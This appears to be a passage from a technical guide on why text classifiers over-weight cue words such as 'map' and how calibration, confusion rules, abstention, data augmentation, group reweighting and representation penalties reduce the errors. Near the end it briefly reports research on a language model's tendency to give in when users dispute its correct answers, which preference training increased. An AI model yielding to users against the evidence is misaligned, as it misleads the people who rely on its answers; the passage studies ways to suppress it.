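A model may be biased towards one label whatever the query is. Fei and colleagues showed this by giving GPT-J strings of random words. When the words came from English in general, the model showed no bias towards "neutral" or "hate". When they came from the tweets it was supposed to classify, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two labels were almost equally common in the data. Words typical of a subject can apparently bias a model towards a label even when they form no message. Random words from the geographic assistant's log, such as "map", "county" and "Leeds", might similarly bias a model towards "map request".

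Their correction measures the lean and divides it out. The team draws random words from its unlabelled queries to make a text of average length, puts the text where the query would go, and records the probability of each label. It repeats this M times and takes the average:

P̄(y) = (1/M) Σ P(y | random text, prompt)

For a real query, the classifier then returns the label y with the largest value of

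P(y | query, prompt) / P̄(y).

Twenty random texts gave a stable estimate, even when their words came from only 50 queries. The next table shows the correction for two queries, using invented probabilities.

| Label | Average on random words | "map out my week" | Corrected | "where are the flood zones near Leeds" | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map request | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
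| Data request | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Explanation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 0.32 | 1.60 |

The correction fixes the first query, whose label changes from "map request" to "other". It breaks the second, which the model had labelled correctly.

Calibration makes a label harder to assign without reducing the influence of the word, because the divisors are the same for every query. Before the correction, the model chooses "map request" over "other" when it is more probable. Afterwards, "map request" has to be more than 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 times as probable. In log-odds, the correction subtracts log 2.5 ≈ 0.92 for every query, so the difference between "map out my week" and "plan out my week" stays the same. Calibration suits a model that overuses "map request" everywhere, and the split by cue word shows whether it does.

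On 24 classification datasets, the correction improved average F1 by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. The gains were largest where the model's bias was strongest. On three sets of tweets, the correction raised GPT-3's F1 with eight demonstrations from 47.4 to 61.8, while increasing the demonstrations to 16 without the correction raised it only to 48.0.

The method helps later models less. Reif and Schwartz found that it mostly failed to help instruction-tuned models when the prompt already had eight or more demonstrations, as many intent prompts do. An older version, which estimates label bias from the model's predictions on a placeholder such as "N/A", made the bias of those models considerably worse. They got better results by estimating the bias from the model's predictions on the demonstrations.

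All of these methods need a probability for every label, which some commercial APIs don't supply. A team can estimate the probabilities by running each prompt many times, but this costs much more (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026, *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*). Long label names add a complication because, according to *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), most corrections assume that each label is a single token. "SHOW LOCATION" is probably more than one token.

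### Rules for commonly confused labels

Gupta and colleagues created a rule for each pair of labels that the model often confused, whereas a definition has to separate its label from all the others at once. They ran the classifier on labelled training texts and counted how often it mistook each label for each of the others. They kept the most frequent confusions, enough to cover 75% of the errors. For every error in those pairs, they had a language model explain what in the text pointed to the correct label and why the wrong one seemed plausible. The language model then condensed the explanations into one short rule per pair.

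For a new text, the system retrieves the ten labels closest to it in meaning and adds the label most often confused with each of them. The classifier receives these candidates and any rules that apply to them. The table gives Qwen3-32B's F1 at the most detailed level of each dataset.

| Prompt | Legal texts (100 labels) | Academic papers (134) | Products (351) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 57.1 | 56.6 | 65.5 |
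| Ten retrieved labels | 54.3 | 53.4 | 66.7 |
| With commonly confused labels added | 58.3 | 53.6 | 74.2 |
| With rules as well | 58.9 | 57.7 | 76.7 |

The gain over listing every label is large for products but only one or two points for the other two datasets, and for academic papers it could be due to chance. Both parts of the method matter. For products, adding the confused labels raised the share of texts whose correct label was among the candidates from 86% to 98%. But with more candidates to choose from, the model's error rate on texts where the correct label was available rose from 15.5% to 21.9%. The rules brought that down to 17.1%. Three smaller models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, also improved on products, from an average of 59.9 to 71.4, using rules written by a much larger model.

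None of these datasets contains intents, but the method is directly relevant to over-weighting because the prompt for the final rules explicitly calls for the misleading similarity. According to one rule, "plant" occurs in both "Plants" and "Gardening Tools", and the category depends on whether the item is a living plant or an accessory. The matching rule for the assistant would be that "map" occurs in both map requests and planning tasks, and the intent depends on whether the user wants to see a place.

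The rules can also create new cue words. The same gardening rule treats "price", "shipping" and "model" as signs of a tool, so it could mislead the classifier about a query on the price of tomato seedlings. When the three researchers reviewed 50 rules, they rejected on average about one in eight as wrong, misleading, incomplete or unhelpful. Someone should read each rule before using it, which is easy for four labels but slow for hundreds.

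The method also requires labelled data and longer prompts. For products, the average prompt grew from 1,344 to 7,139 tokens and the median response time doubled to 0.9 seconds. An assistant with four labels avoids most of this, because all four fit in the prompt and form only six pairs. The 17 false positives in the hand-labelled sample would be enough to draft three rules by hand, but testing those rules would require a fresh sample.

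### Abstaining, asking and using earlier messages

The intent of some queries remains unclear under any prompt. The system can then pass the query to a person, ask the user to clarify, or look at the rest of the conversation.

The simplest way to let a model abstain is to add "if unsure, answer unknown" to the prompt. Grote and colleagues compared this with a separate prompt that asked only whether the query was an outlier. The added phrase detected unlisted intents with higher precision. The separate prompt had higher recall and a better F1, but it required a second call to the model and produced more false alarms.

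Neither makes the models reliably abstain when no label fits. With the added phrase, a majority vote of the four language models labelled 93% of queries with listed intents correctly, but recognised only 42% of those with unlisted intents. "Map out my week" has an unlisted intent, for example, because the assistant has no label for planning. A vote of three small conventional classifiers recognised 38%, but often failed on different queries. Exactly one of the two votes was right on 41% of the queries with unlisted intents. Sending disagreements to a person would therefore catch many errors, but that person would also have to check at least 10% of the queries with listed intents.

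A confidence threshold is more flexible, provided that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Dhar and colleagues measured the average gap between the two on MASSIVE, a set of assistant queries with intent labels. With randomly chosen demonstrations, the gap was 21 percentage points for Phi-4-mini, 17 for Gemma-4-E4B and 11 for Qwen3.5-9B. They then trained a small separate network on other tasks and other models to estimate how reliable a model's next answer is from its record on the demonstrations. This reduced all three gaps to between 4 and 5 points without changing any predicted label.

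The team should check confidence separately for queries with the cue word, because a model can be perfectly calibrated on average and still over-weight that word. If the model in the invented sample reported 90% confidence every time, it would be calibrated on average but right about only 60% of the queries with "map". In the earlier IT-ticket example, where automatic routing is worthwhile above 80% confidence, the system would route every query automatically, including the ones that need help.

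Abstaining on every query that contains "map" isn't a solution either. It would raise precision for "map request" from 0.61 to 0.75, but the system would route only three of the 30 map requests by itself. Recall has to count the map requests on which the system abstained as misses, or abstaining will look like an improvement.

A clarifying question suits a query with two plausible readings. For "Kent census map data", the assistant could ask whether the user wants to see a map or download the file. Suppose a question costs c, a wrong label costs 5, and the user's answer always settles the matter. Asking is then worthwhile when

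c < 5(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the label is right. At c = 0.25, the assistant should ask whenever p is below 0.95. If c is really higher because questions annoy people, that threshold produces far too many of them. A question also can't repair over-weighting in a clear query. Someone who types "map out my week" has already said what they want, and asking whether they would like a map only makes the mistake visible.

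Earlier messages can clarify the intent of some queries without extra effort from the user. After a discussion of essay deadlines, for example, "now map it out" is obviously about planning. The assistant in *Banking Done Right* (2025) classifies each message together with any earlier conversation, although the paper doesn't isolate how much this helps. The history can also mislead the model. If a user's last five messages asked for maps, the model may classify "map out my week" as another map request, so the test set should include conversations in which the intent changes.

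### Reasoning before the label

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and others can do so when prompted. This could help a model identify the thing to be mapped as a week, but the results for classification are uneven.

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compares direct answers with several kinds of reasoning. Its closest task to intent classification is TREC, which labels questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. The table shows accuracy on TREC's 500 test questions. The researchers tried long reasoning on only six of the nine models.

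| Model | Direct answer | "Let's think step by step" | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 92.6% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 90.2% | 89.9% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.1% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 87.9% | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.3% | 87.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.3% | 84.7% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.2% | 76.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
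| Gemma 3 4B | 72.5% | 69.7% | not tested |

Asking the models to reason in steps lowered the accuracy of all four small models and had little effect on most of the large ones. Long reasoning helped five of the six models, though a gain of one or two points is only five or ten questions. A more elaborate method, in which the model explores a tree of possible arguments, lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 54.9%.

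The irony task in the same study is closer to over-weighting in one respect, because the literal wording of an ironic tweet suggests the wrong meaning. Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on this task from 49% to 66% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 72% to 62%. Reasoning can evidently help a model get beyond the literal wording of a text, but a team can't assume that it will help the model it uses.

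Other studies suggest that the benefit of reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that reasoning did worse than direct answers in 14% of comparisons on detailed emotion labels, and in 36% to 57% of comparisons on simpler sentiment tasks. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning often made OpenAI models agree less with people about the tone of financial news, especially in clear cases. The most favourable result comes from a different task, judging the quality of answers. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), on problems that needed reasoning, the reasoning mode alone was right 16.6% of the time and the direct mode alone 1.7%. On ordinary chat, both modes were right 93% of the time.

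For intent classification, the clue-and-reasoning prompt that Alexander and de Vries tried gave a lower F1 than simpler prompts for both of their models. *The Embedder's Dilemma* reports scores for newer models on eight classification tasks, two of them with 60 or more intents. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model, averaged 85.2. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 82.9 without reasoning, slightly above the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 82.5. The models differ in much besides reasoning, so these scores only rule out a large, general advantage for reasoning.

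Reasoning's effect on expense and speed is easier to establish. Reasoning accounted for 28% to 81% of the cost of running the reasoning models in that study. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), Qwen3 models took more than 100 times as long to code tumour diagnoses with reasoning switched on, and were often less accurate.

A team could limit the extra computation by using reasoning only for difficult queries, as *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* suggests for its own task. Low confidence is a poor way to identify those queries here, because an over-weighted word can make a model confidently wrong. Selecting queries that contain "map" would send a fifth of the assistant's traffic to the slower mode. Those queries include 16 of the 17 false positives in the sample, but none of the three misses.

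## Reducing the error by training

Training is worth the effort when a team expects to keep its labels, handles many queries, and has confirmed that a cue word still causes errors after prompt changes. Of the 50,000 queries in the imaginary log, 10,000 contain "map", and the model tested on the hand-labelled sample would wrongly label about 4,000 of those "map request". At that volume, a few weeks of work could be worthwhile. A team that adds a label every month would have to retrain every month, and a service with 200 queries a week could send the doubtful ones to a person.

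A team can change the training data for any model it can fine-tune. Changing the training objective usually requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

### Adding edited queries

Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited copies of training examples. A person changes just enough of a text to make a different label correct, and the model trains on both versions. With two labels, any word that the person leaves alone then appears equally often under each, so it stops predicting either. These four invented items do this for "map":

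| | Map request | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "map" | map the footpaths near Whitby | map the chapters of my thesis |
| Lacks "map" | where are the footpaths near Whitby | outline the chapters of my thesis |

The items create new cues, though, because "Whitby" appears only in map requests and "my" only under "other". Breaking those links too would take more items, such as "why does Whitby have so many footpaths" (explanation) and "map my route to work" (map request).

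Suppose the training data has 100 queries containing "map", of which 80 are map requests and 20 are "other". Adding a copy of every query, edited to reverse its label but keep the word, would give 100 queries under each label. That may overcorrect, because the word is real evidence of a map request. For a query whose other words are neutral, the model would learn a 50% probability of a map request when the true figure is 80%. Adding edited copies of only 40 of the map requests would give 80 map requests and 60 "other" queries, which supplies many more exceptions but keeps some of the correlation.

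Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes (*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, 2019). The table shows the accuracy of a Bi-LSTM, a type of small network that predates today's language models.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
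|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The model trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on the edited ones, so it had relied on words that the editors left in place, such as mentions of a film's genre, which had predicted its rating. Training on both original and edited reviews corrected most of these errors. It also slightly improved results on original reviews, but that could be because the model had twice as many examples. BERT did better on edited reviews, but its accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points on edited inference examples until it was also trained on both kinds.

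Workers in the study took about five minutes to edit each review and earned $10,778 in total. Search queries are much shorter, so editing a few hundred of them should cost far less.

Later studies found that the benefit often doesn't carry over to new kinds of text. Joshi and He (2021) explain why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, using an example from natural language inference. If every edit changes a verb, such as "eating" to "drinking", a model can learn that only verbs matter and then miss a change from "two" children to "three". They fine-tuned RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples and tested it on different kinds of edit.

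| Training data | Accuracy when words are replaced | When words are inserted | When negation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| With replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| With inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on each kind of edit made models more accurate on that kind but less accurate on the others than training on unedited data did. On a set of yes/no questions, however, training with replaced words improved accuracy on every kind of edit tested.

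Joshi and He also analysed a simple linear model in which several features determine the label but editors change only some of them. The unedited features then look as irrelevant as the spurious ones, so the model learns to ignore both. Under the paper's assumptions, training with the edited examples gives worse results than training without them if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the true signal. The crowdworkers' edits even strengthened two known shortcuts in the inference data, negation and shared words, probably because people tend to make the same easy changes.

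For "map", the easy change is "map out my". A team that wrote 500 variations on it might teach the model to label queries containing "map out" as "other", and the model would then mislabel "map out the flood zones near Leeds". Varied edits are safer. In Joshi and He's tests, accuracy on a new dataset rose as the training data included more kinds of edit, with its size held constant. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger, freer edits to reviews. Training on these edits improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new data, and in some settings worked better than training on edits written by people.

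All versions of a query should go into the same set, either training or test. If "map the chapters of my thesis" is in one and "outline the chapters of my thesis" is in the other, the test will be too easy.

### Giving more weight to the exceptions

Group-based methods use the exceptions already in the data. The team forms one group for each combination of cue word and correct label, then measures accuracy in each group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these accuracies. In the table, model A is the one from the hand-labelled sample and model B is an invented alternative. A classification counts as correct if the model is right about whether the query is a map request.

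| Group | Queries | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "map", map request | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| "map", another label | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| No "map", map request | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| No "map", another label | 154 | 153 | 140 |
| Overall accuracy | 200 | 90% | 88% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 67% |

Ordinary training favours model A because it minimises the average loss, in which large groups count most. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g for a model with weights θ, n_g is the size of the group and n is the total, ordinary training looks for

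min over θ of Σ (n_g / n) L_g(θ).

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average with the worst group:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

The training program keeps increasing the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. This can fail when a large model memorises its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group, leaving nothing to rebalance. Stopping training early or penalising large parameter values helps prevent this.

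Deep feature reweighting is simpler. The team trains the model normally, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on a set with the same number of examples from each group, preferably ones the model hasn't trained on. This works if the earlier layers already distinguish a place from a week and the last layer just gives "map" too much weight. UNMASK's gains on toxic comments also came from this method.

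Both methods need examples of every group, including map requests without "map". The sample has only six of those, so model B's worst-group accuracy of 67% is imprecise.

Model B makes four more mistakes than model A, so it is the better choice only if errors on exceptions matter more to a team than other errors, or if the team expects exceptions to become more common.

### Classifiers built on a model's activations

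The training method can affect a classifier's robustness even when the labelled data stays the same. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers that used the activations of seven Qwen and Llama models. Two were small networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce errors. One used the average activation over the prompt, and the other used only the last token's activation.

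Their alternatives, VecStat and NormStat, use labelled examples but no gradient descent. If a prompt has T tokens with activation vectors y₁ to y_T, the simplest version of VecStat calculates the average

S = (1/T) Σ yₜ

and compares it with μₖ, the corresponding average over labelled examples of label k. It returns the label with the highest cosine similarity,

S · μₖ / (‖S‖ ‖μₖ‖),

which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Another version also uses the variance of each coordinate and compares distributions with the KL divergence, a measure of how much they differ. NormStat keeps only the length of each token's vector. Adding a label to either method means calculating one more set of averages, without retraining anything.

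The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of classifiers built on Qwen3-32B. The first two results columns are averages over seven branches of mathematics and nine programming languages. The other columns show accuracy at sorting prompts into mathematics, code and general text, tested on MATH500 and on three sets of rewrites that disguise MATH500 problems as programming.

| Classifier | Branches of mathematics | Programming languages | MATH500 | Mild disguise | Medium | Strong |
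|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, average activation | 78.7 | 100.0 | 86.9 | 11.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Trained, last token | 74.1 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 61.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| VecStat, KL divergence | 53.2 | 99.5 | 96.6 | 70.9 | 32.3 | 0.0 |
| VecStat, cosine | 56.7 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 64.9 | 30.3 | 0.0 |
| NormStat | 35.1 | 57.0 | 97.9 | 92.3 | 80.7 | 0.0 |

The mild disguise adds two to five words such as "function" and "return". The medium one starts with the first line of a Python function, and the strong one presents the problem as a bug report. GPT-5, prompted directly, correctly labelled 98% of the medium rewrites and 64% of the strong ones.

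The trained classifiers were clearly better at telling branches of mathematics apart but much worse at recognising disguised problems. Chen and colleagues suggest that gradient descent places the boundary between labels wherever it best separates the training examples. This helps to distinguish algebra from prealgebra, because training finds the small differences between them. VecStat with cosine similarity labelled only 3% of prealgebra problems correctly, compared with 58% for the network that used the average activation. But if programming words separate code from mathematics almost perfectly in the training data, the same process can make the classifier depend on those words and mislabel a mathematics problem that contains the word "function".

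This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. The trained classifiers used only the model's last block, while VecStat and NormStat used every layer, which could account for some of the difference. The higher accuracy and the lower robustness also come from different tasks. On the three-way task, the network that used the average activation wasn't more accurate than VecStat even on ordinary problems. It scored 95.9% on new problems from GSM8K, the source of its mathematics training data, while VecStat scored 100%.

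NormStat's results on the disguised problems look better than they are. Every problem in that test is mathematics, so a classifier that always answered "mathematics" would score 100%. NormStat recognised only 25% of the coding prompts in another test set, HumanEval, which suggests it is biased against answering "code". VecStat recognised at least 98% of them, so its advantage on the disguised problems is more convincing.

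The ranking also changes with the model. On Llama-3.2-1B, the last-token network scored 95.7% on the mild disguise and 86.8% on the medium one, higher than VecStat or NormStat. Some trained networks' scores varied greatly between runs. With Qwen3-8B, the last-token network averaged 37% on the mild disguise, with a standard deviation of 32 points.

Chen and colleagues also tested prompts with more than one intent by joining mathematics and code in five known proportions. They compared the probability each classifier assigned to "mathematics" with the true share of mathematics in the prompt. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error for Qwen3-1.7B.

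| Classifier | Code first | Mathematics first |
|---|---|---|
| VecStat | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| NormStat | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Trained, average activation | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Trained, last token | 0.24 | 0.27 |

VecStat was usually the most accurate, but the trained network with the average activation beat it on two of the four models when the mathematics came first. Reliable probabilities would help an assistant decide when to ask a clarifying question. However, the share of text is a poor measure of intent. For example, someone who pastes 50 lines of code and asks for the sum of two numbers in it wants arithmetic, even though nearly all of the prompt is code.

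A team choosing between such classifiers for the geographic assistant should therefore compare them on exceptions such as "map out my week" as well as on ordinary queries.

### Penalising reliance on a feature

Group-based methods can't help if the training data has no exceptions. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied this situation with photographs of birds. All the waterbirds in their training data were on water and all the landbirds on land, so a model could fit the labels using the background instead of the bird.

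Their method, reliance shaping, adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × average of ν², where ν = ∇s(z) · v.

Here z is the vector of activations at a chosen layer, s(z) is the score for a label, and v is the direction in which z moves when the background changes. ν measures how quickly the score changes along that direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To find v, the researchers showed the model 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaged the differences in its activations, which didn't require knowing which birds were waterbirds. Minimal pairs such as "map out my week" and "plan my week" could be used to find a direction for "map" in the same way.

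Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with different versions of the penalty. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs, using X-rays in which every patient with the condition had a chest drain and no other patient did. Worst-group accuracy was 33% with ordinary training and 56% with balanced data. Some versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56%, even when a language model, rather than a person, had picked out the suspicious features. Each test group had only 25 patients. The method also still needed some patients who broke the link between drains and collapsed lungs, because the researchers chose its settings using a balanced, labelled validation set.

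A low penalty doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped using a feature. Fel and colleagues describe three ways in which the background disappeared from the direction they were monitoring:

- **It moved.** When v stayed fixed, training encoded the background in a different direction, which the penalty didn't cover. Recalculating v every 100 steps largely solved this.
- **It disappeared.** Some versions of the penalty multiply ν by the strength of the feature, so the model can reduce the penalty by no longer representing the background.
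- **It became nonlinear.** This happened with rival methods that erase a feature from a layer. Linear probes could barely detect the background there, but a nonlinear one still could, and linear probes worked again two layers later.

A model that identifies birds can lose information about the background without harm, but losing "map" would harm an intent classifier, which needs the word for queries such as "map Leeds". Whatever a probe shows, the team should run its minimal pairs again on the retrained model, because they directly test the labels it assigns.

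Of these experiments, the closest to intent classification dealt with a language model's tendency to give in when users dispute its answers. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour some responses over others, normally increased this tendency in OLMo 3 7B. One version of the penalty prevented the increase and kept nearly all of the improvement on benchmarks, but several others failed. The task is still very different from labelling short queries, because the direction represented a general habit of agreeing, which the researchers wanted to suppress everywhere, whereas a classifier should give weight to "map" in some queries and not in others.

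Fel and colleagues tested conditional rules on images by training a classifier to recognise a breed of dog by its tongue when the tongue was visible and otherwise by its ears. An equivalent rule for the assistant would penalise reliance on "map" only when the thing to be mapped isn't a place. Nobody has tried this for intents, and it would require a reliable way to detect places in the activations. A team that could do that might get most of the benefit just by giving the classifier that information.

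### Errors in the training labels

None of these methods works well if the training labels contain the same error. Suppose a team labels its training data with the rule that every query containing "map" is a map request. In the sample of 200 queries, this rule mislabels 22 (11%). If those errors were random, about 14 of the 16 exceptions containing "map" would still have the correct label, and a model could learn from them. But the rule mislabels all 16, so the model learns the rule. It then scores perfectly if the test labels also come from the rule.

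Group-based methods make this worse, because the group of queries that contain "map" but have another label would be empty, so the data would appear to have no exceptions.

A trained model can sometimes do better than the rules that labelled its data. Llama models fine-tuned on ORCAS-I labels had higher recall than the rules behind those labels, but the labels came from a vote among many rules rather than from one word.

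*Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (Tsymbalov, 2025) measured how wrong labels affect an intent classifier for Russian customer-support messages with about 250 intents. In one experiment, Tsymbalov gave a growing share of the training messages the label of the most similar other intent. Accuracy fell gradually until about 70% of the labels had changed, then quickly. In another, Tsymbalov deleted the messages instead, and accuracy fell faster. Deletion probably hurt rare intents most, because they had few examples.

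The classifier's tolerance for wrong labels offers limited reassurance, because some messages fit two intents and the replacement label may have been acceptable or even better than the original. The changes also weren't tied to a particular word, and a much smaller share of wrong labels could do serious damage if they all fell on the exceptions to one cue word. The deletion result is another reason not to filter out every doubtful query with "map".

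Labels from another language model can have the same weakness as labels from a rule. Tsymbalov asked Llama 3.3 70B whether the classifier's predicted intents were right. Its answers matched those of experts 87% of the time, compared with 80% for the company's regular annotators. But Llama caught only 46% of the wrong predictions, while the annotators caught 83%. A team that used Llama to approve training labels would have kept more than half of the errors. When Llama could skip uncertain cases, it judged 57% of all cases and caught 86% of the wrong predictions among them.

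Tsymbalov didn't compare classifiers trained on human labels with classifiers trained on model labels, so it is unclear how much of this error a new classifier would learn from model labels. A cautious team can use a model to label most of its training data and have people label the queries that contain a confirmed cue word, plus a random sample of the rest.
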